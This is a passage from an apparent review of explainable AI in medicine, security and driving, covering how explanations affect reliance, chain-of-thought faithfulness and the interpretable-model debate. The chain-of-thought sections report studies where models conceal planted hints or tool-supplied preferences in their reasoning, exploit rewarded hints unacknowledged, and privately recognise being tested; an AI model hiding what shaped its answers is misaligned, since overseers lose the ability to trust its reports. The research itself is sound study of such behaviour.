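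Reviews of medical studies have reached similar conclusions. In the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 76 of 87 comparisons favoured clinicians with AI over clinicians alone, but explanations had both good and bad effects. Ud Din and colleagues reported that attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system but had a less clear effect on their decisions. They called the evidence "methodologically fragile" and rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

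Clinicians' opinions of explanations are a poor guide to whether the explanations change their decisions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite a study by Myura Nagendran and colleagues in which 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses. The AI's suggestions influenced the doses, but adding a list of important features did not increase that influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations affected their prescriptions. A hospital that surveyed its staff about a new heat map could therefore get enthusiastic answers even if the heat map had no effect on their decisions.

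### Security analysts

There is much less evidence about security analysts, and most of it comes from interviews and surveys. In 2022, Håkon Svee Eriksson and Gudmund Grov interviewed analysts about alerts with SHAP and LIME explanations. The analysts found it useful to see which features mattered, but the study did not measure whether the explanations helped them classify more alerts correctly. In 2025, Nidhi Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 people and interviewed 24 about explanations in security centres. Participants were willing to accept a less accurate system if its explanations seemed relevant and well supported. This preference could lead a team to choose a worse detector because its explanations are plausible.

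The closest thing to a field test is a 2022 pilot study by Megan Nyre-Yu and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. They added explanation tools to software that analysts already used and recorded what the analysts did. The analysts rarely used the explanations, and their decisions did not become more accurate. Without random assignment, the pilot cannot show that the explanations had no effect. It does show that busy analysts may ignore explanations, a problem that a laboratory trial would miss because participants usually have to look at them.

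The missing trial of whether explanations help security analysts would be fairly simple. Researchers could give analysts the same mix of true and false alerts, add explanations to a random subset, and measure errors and time taken. Time matters more here than in most medical trials, because an explanation that takes 30 seconds to read would add more than eight hours of work per 1,000 alerts.

### Drivers and passengers

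Most controlled experiments on explanations in cars have tested short messages written by the researchers, not explanations computed from a network. In a 2015 simulator study, Jeamin Koo and colleagues tested messages that an automatic braking system gave before it acted. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing, such as "The car is braking", drove poorly. Drivers who heard only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", drove better and preferred the message. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but liked the message less. This is one of the few driving studies to measure what people did as well as how they felt.

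The timing of an explanation also affects trust. Na Du and colleagues (2019) tested 32 people in a simulator and found that explanations given before the car acted were associated with higher trust and a stronger preference for the automated car. The explanations made no difference to anxiety or mental workload.

Gwangbin Kim and colleagues (2023) studied this question on real roads, using mixed-reality displays in vehicles. Showing passengers what the car had detected improved their trust and their awareness of the situation, even when the displays gave no reason for the car's actions. An end-to-end network may not produce a list of detections to show passengers.

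Wrong explanations can make people trust a car less even when it drives well. In a simulated driving study with 232 participants, Robert Kaufman and colleagues varied the accuracy of the explanations while keeping the driving the same. Errors in the explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and lowered their opinion of its driving. Losing trust is reasonable if the explanation is faithful, because a car that misidentifies an object may make a worse mistake later, but if a separate program wrote the explanation, the error may be unrelated to the driving.

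These experiments provide little evidence about whether explanations improve safety. A passenger in a fully automated car often has no decision to make, so researchers measure trust and comfort instead. The safety driver in the Uber crash did have a decision to make, but was looking at a phone, so an explanation on a screen would not have helped. It might also have distracted a driver who was watching the road.

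### Why explanations can increase over-reliance

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Participants did tasks such as judging the tone of product reviews and answering questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each could have corrected the other, but their combined accuracy was no higher with explanations than when people saw only the AI's confidence.

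Many explanations present only the evidence for a prediction, which tends to make people find it more convincing, even when it is wrong. Grad-CAM leaves out of its map any areas that count against the prediction. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the similar images all had the predicted label, so a person who saw a wrong prediction of melanoma also saw several real melanomas. GPT-4V likewise wrote reasons for whatever the classifier had predicted.

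Many explanations also do not help people check whether the AI's answer is right. Suppose a doctor sees our usual patient's score of 1 on the two-finding alarm, with 2/3 of the credit for cloudiness and 1/3 for fluid. The doctor can confirm on the X-ray that both findings are present. But the attribution does not show whether a patient with these findings needs attention, and it would be the same if the alarm were wrong about this patient. In a 2023 paper, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations help people do better than either they or the AI would alone only when they make it possible to verify the answer, and that most do not.

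Checking an AI's answer also takes effort. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked 731 people to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the task was hard and they made its answer much easier to check, but not when checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the maze. This may help explain why the factory workers in Senoner and colleagues' study caught more of the model's mistakes, since a highlighted spot on a circuit board takes only a moment to inspect.

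More detail can make errors harder to notice. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices using simple linear models. Some participants saw the model's features and weights, while others saw only its prediction. Those who saw the weights were better at predicting what the model would do but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The weights described the model exactly, so this problem would remain even if every explanation method were accurate.

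### What reduces it

The best-tested remedy for over-reliance is to make people think before they can accept an AI's advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people decide first, wait for the AI's answer or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance among the 199 participants, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoyed thinking hard about problems.

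Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants made a diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's answer. The two groups were about equally accurate. However, among doctors with written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. Deciding first may therefore preserve independent judgement even when it does not change average accuracy.

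Another option is to use the AI to check finished work. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight sleep specialists to mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings. When the specialists used the AI to review their own marks, the explained version improved their performance by about 30% more than the unexplained one. The explained version showed the model's confidence and threshold as well as DeepLIFT attributions, so the extra improvement may not have come from the attributions. Kraft and colleagues measured performance against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, which favours anyone who follows the AI. The reviews took longer, and most of the specialists preferred to have help from the start.

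Expertise also helps, although experts can still be misled. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in which better-written reasons led readers to accept more correct advice and possibly more wrong advice. Song and colleagues suggest that expertise may protect readers from persuasive but incorrect reasons.

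Any measure that makes people more sceptical can also make them reject good advice. In *Calibrating Reliance*, over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings made a decision before seeing the AI's answer. The advice raised their accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and ignoring good advice was a more common and more serious mistake than following bad advice. A hospital therefore needs to know how often its model is wrong, and how often its doctors notice, before it decides which mistake to discourage.

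## Written reasoning from language models compared with rule traces

The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial did best when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before its diagnosis. Such text, also called a chain of thought, reads rather like one of MYCIN's rule traces because it moves from findings to a conclusion in medical terms. But MYCIN printed the rules it had run, whereas a language model's text is less closely tied to the computation behind its answer.

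### Text before the answer and text after it

A language model generates text one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. If *x* is the question, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the tokens of the reasoning and *y* is the answer, the probability of the whole output is

P(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, *y* | *x*) = P(*r*₁ | *x*) × P(*r*₂ | *x*, *r*₁) × … × P(*y* | *x*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)

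In the last factor, the model calculates the answer from both the question and the reasoning, so a different intermediate step can lead to a different answer. But a detail in the question can also affect the answer directly, without passing through the reasoning. Each factor also represents a run through all the network's layers, and the text contains only the token that run produced. Later runs can use attention to access internal results from earlier runs that never appeared in the text.

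A justification written after an answer cannot have affected that answer. GPT-4V's reasons in the dermatology experiment were of this kind, because a separate classifier had already made the diagnosis. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes how to produce both genuine reasoning and justifications for comparison. For genuine reasoning, the researchers ask a model to solve a problem step by step and put its answer on the last line. For a justification, they give it the correct answer and ask for "clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning that leads to this answer", which produces text that a reader could easily mistake for genuine reasoning.

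Written reasoning that appears before a model's answer may not have produced that answer. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model may keep generating reasoning long after its answer is settled, and this later text serves as a justification. The paper also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) similarly reports that the text influences the answer more on problems that take more computation and in models trained to reason. A complicated dose calculation is therefore more likely to come with faithful reasoning than a diagnosis the model could have given immediately.

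Researchers can measure how much written reasoning influences a model's answer by editing the reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) instead inserts a false motive, such as a made-up reason for not mentioning Einstein. As the title indicates, the insertions affected what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose this.

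### Planted hints

Text that influences the answer may still leave out something else that did. To test for this, researchers add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In the version in *CRoS* (2026), they start with questions that a model answers correctly, add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. The score is then

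acknowledgement rate = (switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

*CRoS* uses open-ended questions because a model could pick the hinted option by chance if there were only four to choose from.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of whether a language model's written reasoning mentions what biased its answer. In one experiment, they gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. Across the biases the team tried, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The team read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

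Those models had not been trained to reason at length. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had, using six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer in the question's metadata. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness. When training rewarded the models for exploiting hints, their reasoning acknowledged this less than 2% of the time.

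Young then used the same kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each kind. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The average rate was 53.9% when the hint was a user's suggestion.

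These rates are approximate. In related work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The choice of classification method could therefore account for a gap of five points between two models, but not a gap of 50.

Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A keyword search is weak evidence for that, because a model can mention a hint without recognising its effect, and a short answer leaves out many things. Still, a doctor who reads only the final answer would usually not find out about the hint.

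### Preferences in retrieved documents

A hint in the question is easier to notice than one in a retrieved document. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as political leaning. They put this information in either the user's message or the output of a software tool, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. Among answers that matched the preference, they counted how often the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer.

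For all 15 models, this rate was lower when the information came from a tool, and lower when the model had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points to 77. To show how often a reader would miss the influence, Gema and colleagues also calculated

unrecorded share = (share of answers that match) × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half of the answers match and 60% of those record the decision, the unrecorded share is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The unrecorded share was higher for tools on every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

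A hospital assistant that retrieves a patient's notes could come across an earlier doctor's guess in the same way. However, many matching answers could be coincidences, since each preference had only two sides and between 43% and 58% of answers matched, depending on the condition. In those cases, there would be no influence for the reasoning to record. The researchers required that the model take no firm position without the preference, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Part of the gap could therefore arise because models ignored the tool's output more often.

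Telling the models to state the source of each piece of information and how it had shaped the answer did not reliably help. The gap between message and tool narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less informative about preferences in the user's message.

Gema and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge from each conversation whether the answer had been tailored. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73 with the reasoning included. Removing the reasoning lowered the AUC by no more than 0.019, so the reasoning added very little to what this monitor could infer from the rest of the conversation.

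### Reports on a dementia prediction

In medicine, language models also write up explanations that another method calculates. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, trained models to predict whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. The models used six kinds of data, including MRI, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid and genotype. Shapley values divided each prediction among the six, and a language model turned the results into a report of up to 200 words for a doctor. The report is a justification written after the prediction, and errors can arise in either the Shapley values or the text.

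Many patients have not had the more expensive tests, so the software may fill in an average value or some other substitute. The Shapley calculation can then give credit to a test that nobody carried out. To measure this, Kamalov took 307 people with complete data, hid up to four of the six kinds of data, and calculated

phantom share = Σ|φₖ| over the missing kinds / Σ|φₖ| over all six kinds

where φₖ is the Shapley value of kind *k*. Across five ways of handling missing data, the average phantom share was 12% to 23%. With all four kinds missing, it was 28% to 45%. Filling in averages appeared to solve the problem when the baseline was also an average patient, because the substitute and the baseline were identical and the missing data got no credit. With a baseline drawn from a sample of real patients, the share for this method was 18%.

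Kamalov treats all credit given to the substitute as unfaithful. That seems too strict, since the substitute is a real input and can change the model's output, so an attribution that credits it may describe the model correctly. The mistake is to present that credit as evidence about the patient.

Three small open language models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 51,200 reports. When the prompt did not state which tests were missing, the open models acknowledged a missing test in 48% of cases. Naming the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88%. About 3% of the open models' reports on people with complete data wrongly stated that something was missing.

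Doctors may benefit most from explanations of which test to order next, but the language models did badly at giving them. In 71% of their claims about missing tests, the open models said that the test would change the assessment. When Kamalov restored the data, the predicted probability moved by 10 percentage points or more in only 26% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 more often made the opposite mistake of saying that a missing test would not change the assessment when it did. Its claims were right 17% of the time with the basic prompt and 82% with a template that asked about each missing test.

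When software checked Claude's claims and sent back the wrong ones for revision, accuracy reached 99.9%. The software could do this only because it had the hidden results; if a patient had not had the scan, it could not check the claim.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported the attributions much more accurately than the open models did. With the basic prompt, about 57% of the open models' reports contained at least one claim that reversed the direction of an effect. Claude made two such errors in 4,228 claims. A stronger language model can therefore avoid most errors in describing the attributions, but its report will still repeat any fault in the attributions themselves.

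### Driving models that give reasons

Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo-R1 gives a short written reason with its planned path, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is entering the road. Nvidia reported that the model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult situations than a version that gave only a path.

Nvidia also tested whether the written reasons matched the car's actions. Its software converted each planned path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and compared them with the behaviour described in the text. Training that rewarded agreement improved it by 37%. This training makes the text less likely to describe braking while the car accelerates, but the comparison does not test whether the stated cause is the real one. If the text says the car braked for a pedestrian, but the network was responding to brake lights ahead, the text and the action still match.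 Removing the pedestrian in a simulator would expose the mistake, because the car would still brake.

In 2025, Xurui Song and colleagues tested whether the reasoning affects the path. They trained driving models to write reasoning before planning, then removed different kinds of information. Planning scores dropped sharply without data on the car's own motion and route, but changed little without the reasoning. They concluded that the reasoning was largely a by-product in these models. They did not test Alpamayo-R1, whose training explicitly links the text to the path, so the result may not apply to it.

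A crash investigator would still want a language model's written reasons, but would first have to establish that they had influenced the steering and braking. In the Uber case, the log contained labels and predicted paths that later modules used. A log of written reasons might look just as informative even if the reasons had not affected the driving.

### How each compares with a rule trace

| | Is it the computation itself? | Does it use the field's vocabulary? | Is it complete? | Does it say why a step is sound? | How would someone find an error? |
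|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | Yes | Yes | For the rules, but not the strategy | Rarely | Have a specialist read the rules |
| Attribution | No | Only if the inputs do | No | No | Change the input and rerun the model |
| Surrogate | No | Only if the inputs do | For itself, but not for the network | No | Compare its answers with the network's |
| Written reasoning | Partly | Yes | No | Often | Plant a hint, or edit the text and rerun the model |

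A rule trace records the steps that produced the answer, while attributions and surrogate models come from separate procedures. A language model's written reasoning is part of the computation because the model uses it to generate the answer, but most of the computation happens inside the model's layers.

Afroogh and colleagues argue that we can never know that a surrogate is completely faithful to a black box, because the black box would then count as interpretable. This claim is too strong if faithfulness means giving the same outputs, since a large network might compute a simple function that a small model could match exactly. It is more convincing if faithfulness means following the same internal steps. The two-finding alarm gives the same scores with one hidden unit as with two, but a description of one network's steps would be wrong about the other's.

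The rules in MYCIN named organisms and stains because specialists had helped write them. Attributions and surrogates describe a decision in terms of the model's inputs, which is meaningful when the input is "asthma" in a patient record but not when it is the brightness of a pixel. A language model can write "cloudiness in the lower left lung" whatever form its input takes. This helps a doctor, but an unfounded statement will also sound expert.

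Rule traces, attributions, written reasoning and surrogate trees all give incomplete explanations. MYCIN's trace omitted the reasons for the order of its questions. The attribution (2/3, 1/3) for our usual patient adds up to the alarm's score but does not show that the score had stopped rising. Written reasoning could state that the cloudiness was already enough, so the fluid made no difference. That would be more useful than two fractions, but the hint experiments show that such text can omit what changed the answer. A surrogate tree shows every step of its own decision but not how the network reached the same decision.

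Written reasoning is strongest at explaining why a step makes sense. Medical texts give the reason young children should not take tetracycline, so a language model can explain it, which MYCIN could not. An attribution does not explain why a finding should raise the score, and a surrogate could reproduce the asthma rule without indicating that better treatment was the cause. But a medically sound reason may not be why the model gave its answer. Clancey's program for explaining the meningitis rules had the same limitation. Rule traces often lacked justification, but they were faithful by construction, which written reasoning is not guaranteed to be.

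A specialist could spot a wrong rule in MYCIN's trace, and changing that rule changed the program. A specialist can also spot a medical mistake in a language model's written reasoning, but correcting the sentence doesn't change the model. If the sentence is medically correct, only an experiment can show whether it misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

Attributions need to be tested with experiments too. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that attributions, sparse autoencoders and other methods can all give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. One can at least count a surrogate's disagreements with the network. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 44% of the 34 people said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge.

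### Why Anthropic's team changed its goal

A full account of a network's own mechanisms would be the closest equivalent to a rule trace. Anthropic's interpretability team long worked towards this by breaking networks into understandable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, and safety researchers already need answers about particular incidents, such as AI systems attacking real computers or trying to hide forbidden actions.

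Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. High acknowledgement rates in today's open models therefore don't guarantee high rates in later models, which may do more of their reasoning internally.

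Translating internal activity into text has proved more practical. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One turns the numbers inside a network into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from that description. When the team tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model had recognised that it was being tested, although its own text did not mention this.

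An accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the description is true. The training does not directly reward faithfulness, and the two models could in principle use words in a way that misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their cases with other methods. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

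Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Some researchers are more hopeful about the original goal. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most individual units, even in models with trillions of weights. He attributes the confusing units in an influential early image network mainly to its design and to weak tools, and reports that 99% to 100% of the last layer's units are easy to interpret in improved versions. If this working hypothesis holds, researchers would have names for the network's parts, but they would still have to trace which parts affected one patient's score to explain it.

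## The dispute over explained black boxes in high-stakes decisions

MYCIN's traces were faithful because the program ran the rules it printed. Some researchers want to return to such models wherever a mistake could ruin a life. Others would test opaque models thoroughly and do without explanations of individual cases. Defenders of post-hoc explanations consider them useful approximations. More recently, some have complained that researchers keep inventing explanation methods without settling what the explanations are for.

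### The case for readable models

Rudin argues that developers should stop explaining black boxes and build interpretable-by-design models instead. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate, from more than 130 pieces of information, whether the police will arrest a defendant again. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules from data on Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

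CORELS searches for the list of rules *f* that minimises

share of training cases that *f* gets wrong + λ × number of rules in *f*

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem, but CORELS solved it for the Broward County data in under a minute.

A short model is less prone to clerical mistakes. If 1% of entries contain an error, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one. A judge can also see what a short model leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

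However, the COMPAS comparison provides little evidence about deep networks. As Rudin acknowledges, experts designed COMPAS from surveys, and it would probably be readable if the company published it. The comparison shows that this secret model was no more accurate than three simple rules, but it doesn't show whether such rules can match a deep network.

Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which whoever deploys the black box must prove that no such model exists. Nobody can try every possible model, so this requirement would be close to a ban. Rudin's weaker proposal would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. That seems more practical, and it would give hospitals and courts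 the figures they need to judge whether using a black box is justified.

### Whether a perfect explanation would replace the model

Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", in that they must differ from the model somewhere. An explanation that completely matched the model's computation would be equal to the model, making the original unnecessary. Rudin concludes that if a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, people cannot trust the explanation, and so they cannot trust the model either.

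This argument shows that an explanation of a black box must leave something out, but not that what remains is false. For example, it is exactly true that the two-finding alarm's score is 1 whenever the findings add up to at least 1, though this covers only half of all possible combinations. The statement can't replace the alarm, but it would never mislead a doctor about the cases it covers. A counterfactual can also be true without replacing the model.

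The argument has more force against global surrogates, which give an answer for every input. But hospital software could run both models on each patient and withhold the explanation when they disagree. The software could not detect a surrogate that gives the same answer for different reasons. Rudin describes a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in the available data. A surrogate could imitate this model quite well with a rule about race. A judge would read that the model had predicted an arrest because the defendant was black, although the model had never used race. This objection is better than the one about perfect copies because it holds no matter how closely the two models' answers agree.

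Readable models can also mislead. *No silver bullet* points out that an explanation read directly from a decision tree may contain any number of unnecessary conditions. Suppose a tree first checks whether fluid is at full strength and sounds the alarm if it is. Otherwise, it checks cloudiness and sounds the alarm if that is at full strength. For our patient, the path through the tree is "fluid is not at full strength, and cloudiness is". A doctor might think the lower level of fluid contributed to the alarm, but the alarm would have sounded with more fluid too. Software can efficiently remove such conditions from decision trees, so this is a reason to compute the explanation rather than to avoid the tree.

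### How accurate readable models are

Rudin calls it a myth that a more accurate model has to be harder to understand, at least for records with meaningful columns such as age or blood pressure. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, while reading the models and correcting the data made a larger difference. Similarly, the neural network was only slightly more accurate than logistic regression on the records of the 14,199 pneumonia patients. In security, Arp and colleagues' linear model outperformed the deep network VulDeePecker.

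Interpretability is harder to achieve with images. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains in image analysis and proposes building some interpretability into them. The main attempts are prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with examples learned in training.

Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested one called IAIA-BL at hospitals where it had not been trained. It compares the edge of a breast mass with stored examples and scores three types of edge: smooth, blurred and spiky. It then combines the scores with one fixed weight for each type:

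probability of cancer = σ(*w*₁ × smooth + *w*₂ × blurred + *w*₃ × spiky + constant)

σ converts the total into a probability. A smooth edge lowers this probability, and a spiky one raises it considerably. Moffett and colleagues compared IAIA-BL with ProtoPNet, the more general prototype network it is based on, and with VGG-16, a standard opaque network. All three were trained on the same mammograms from Duke University.

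| | AUC for cancer, Duke | AUC for cancer, Emory | AUC for type of edge, Duke | AUC for type of edge, Emory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| VGG-16 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The opaque network had the highest AUC for cancer at Emory University, but only 103 test images came from there, 27 of them of cancers, so the results are compatible with anything from no difference in accuracy to one large enough to matter to patients. With thresholds set on the Duke images to miss fewer than 20% of cancers, IAIA-BL and VGG-16 each caught 26 of the 27 cancers at Emory. IAIA-BL also raised false alarms for 65 of the 76 harmless masses, compared with 43 for VGG-16. Part of this gap may come from thresholds that did not suit the new hospital.

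IAIA-BL kept its attention on the mass at every site, and Moffett and colleagues conclude that its interpretability generalised even though its accuracy did not. This is true of where it looked, but its explanation also includes a type of edge, and at Emory it recognised blurred edges no better than chance. Some of this may reflect disagreement between radiologists, because one person had labelled all the Duke images and several people had labelled Emory's. A faithful explanation can still give a poor reason, but a radiologist who sees "spiky" beside a smooth mass can at least notice the mistake, which a probability alone would hide.

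A radiologist can only partly follow the comparison with stored examples, because a deep network computes how similar two edges are. The radiologist can see that the model matched two edges, but not which property they shared.

In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 486 medical imaging studies that used prototypes and examined 101 of them in detail. Several report matching the accuracy of black boxes. Only 26 of the 101 offer explicit explanations based on parts of images or on cases, and only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful. Other studies use prototypes for purposes such as learning from fewer labelled images, and some networks discard them after training. Doctors may therefore be unable to follow a model even if its product description mentions prototypes.

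*An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* describes a prototype network for three-dimensional mammograms. Its AUC was 0.81 on the images used to choose its settings but 0.66 on new ones. Opaque networks also tend to do worse on new images, so comparing the two kinds of model fairly requires tuning both with equal care and testing them on the same patients from several hospitals.

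### Validating performance instead

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should put accuracy before explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also done harm. For many years, surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. London concludes that hospitals should judge a model as they judge a drug, by testing it for a specific use, and that a blanket preference for simpler models could lead to deaths.

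*Stop comparing spells* describes a hypothetical case in which a readable model with five measurements predicts 75% of imminent cardiac arrests in intensive care, and an opaque one with hundreds of variables predicts 85%. For every 1,000 patients about to have an arrest, the opaque model would warn staff about 100 more. The paper argues that such gaps often reflect too little investment in readable models. The example leaves out false alarms, and staff might start to ignore a model that raised too many.

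Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that existing methods for explaining one patient's result are unlikely to give doctors what they want, such as grounds for trust or protection against bias. They recommend rigorous validation as a more direct way to reach these goals. Afroogh and colleagues, who include Ghassemi, want qualified experts to check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and then certify the system. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can rest on a good record even if nobody understands the system.

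The asthma rule is a hard case for this view. London replies that the rule correctly predicted what happened under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to send home. This is a good diagnosis, but ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. The test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients, so the rule made the model look better. A trial that followed the model's advice could have exposed the error, but only by putting asthmatic patients at risk, so reading the model's weight on asthma was an easier and safer way to find it.

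The comparison with drugs is also weak because aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, while a network's accuracy may depend on the scanner, the patients and local habits. London therefore asks for tests on several datasets and for continued monitoring after a model enters use.

People may also fail to act on a system that performs well. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) discusses software that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests on their own. The software recognised more, and did so faster. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who did not, because they rarely acted on the alerts adequately. They did this even though they knew how well the software had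 performed.

Amann and colleagues suggest that the dispatchers may have lacked trust in the software because it raised many false alarms and did not show which part of the call had caused an alert. The trial does not show that an explanation would have helped. Fewer than 1% of the calls involve a cardiac arrest, so most alerts can be false even if the detector is good, as can also happen when detecting attacks on a network. A dispatcher could know that the software was good on average and still reasonably doubt a particular alert. Amann and colleagues conclude that the need for explanation depends on the system's users, its role in the decision and the setting.

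### Explanations as useful approximations

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations do not reproduce a model's reasoning, but deny that this makes them useless. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. Similarly, an explanation could help a doctor predict how the output would change for a slightly different patient, and so decide how much weight to give the output. They also object to treating the black box as a single problem with a single solution, because justifying a decision, detecting discrimination and settling a disagreement between doctor and software may each need a different remedy.

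Hatherley and colleagues compare the software with human experts, whose explanations often do not match the mental process behind their judgements. These explanations can also be biased or make people overconfident, yet doctors rely on them. They see no reason to hold software to a higher standard.

Their premise is sound, since neither Clancey's physicians nor the analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study could reliably explain their own good decisions. But a colleague's reason is usually a claim about the patient, such as that a shadow has a sharp edge, which the doctor can check on the scan. A heat map gives the doctor no such claim to check, and it can't answer further questions as a colleague can. The comparison fairly answers anyone who rejects an explanation only because it does not reproduce the reasoning, but it cannot show that the explanation helps.

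Hatherley and colleagues give an example that limits their own argument. A manager rejects a proposal, citing lack of money, but the real reason is fear of how the change would affect the manager's own job. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but if a colleague found the money, the decision would stay the same. An explanation of a model can fail in the same way. A doctor who wants to predict the model's behaviour needs an accurate account of how its output responds to changes in the input, though not of every internal step. In Bilodeau and colleagues' tests, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at this.

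Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists were more accurate with heat maps, as evidence of practical benefit. They add that experts with heat maps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this was true only of the factory workers in the study.

Hatherley and colleagues do not want hospitals to depend on these explanations alone. They recommend telling doctors how a system was designed, what data it learned from and where it is known to fail. They also call for training and for monitoring after installation, much as London does.

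### A field without clear aims

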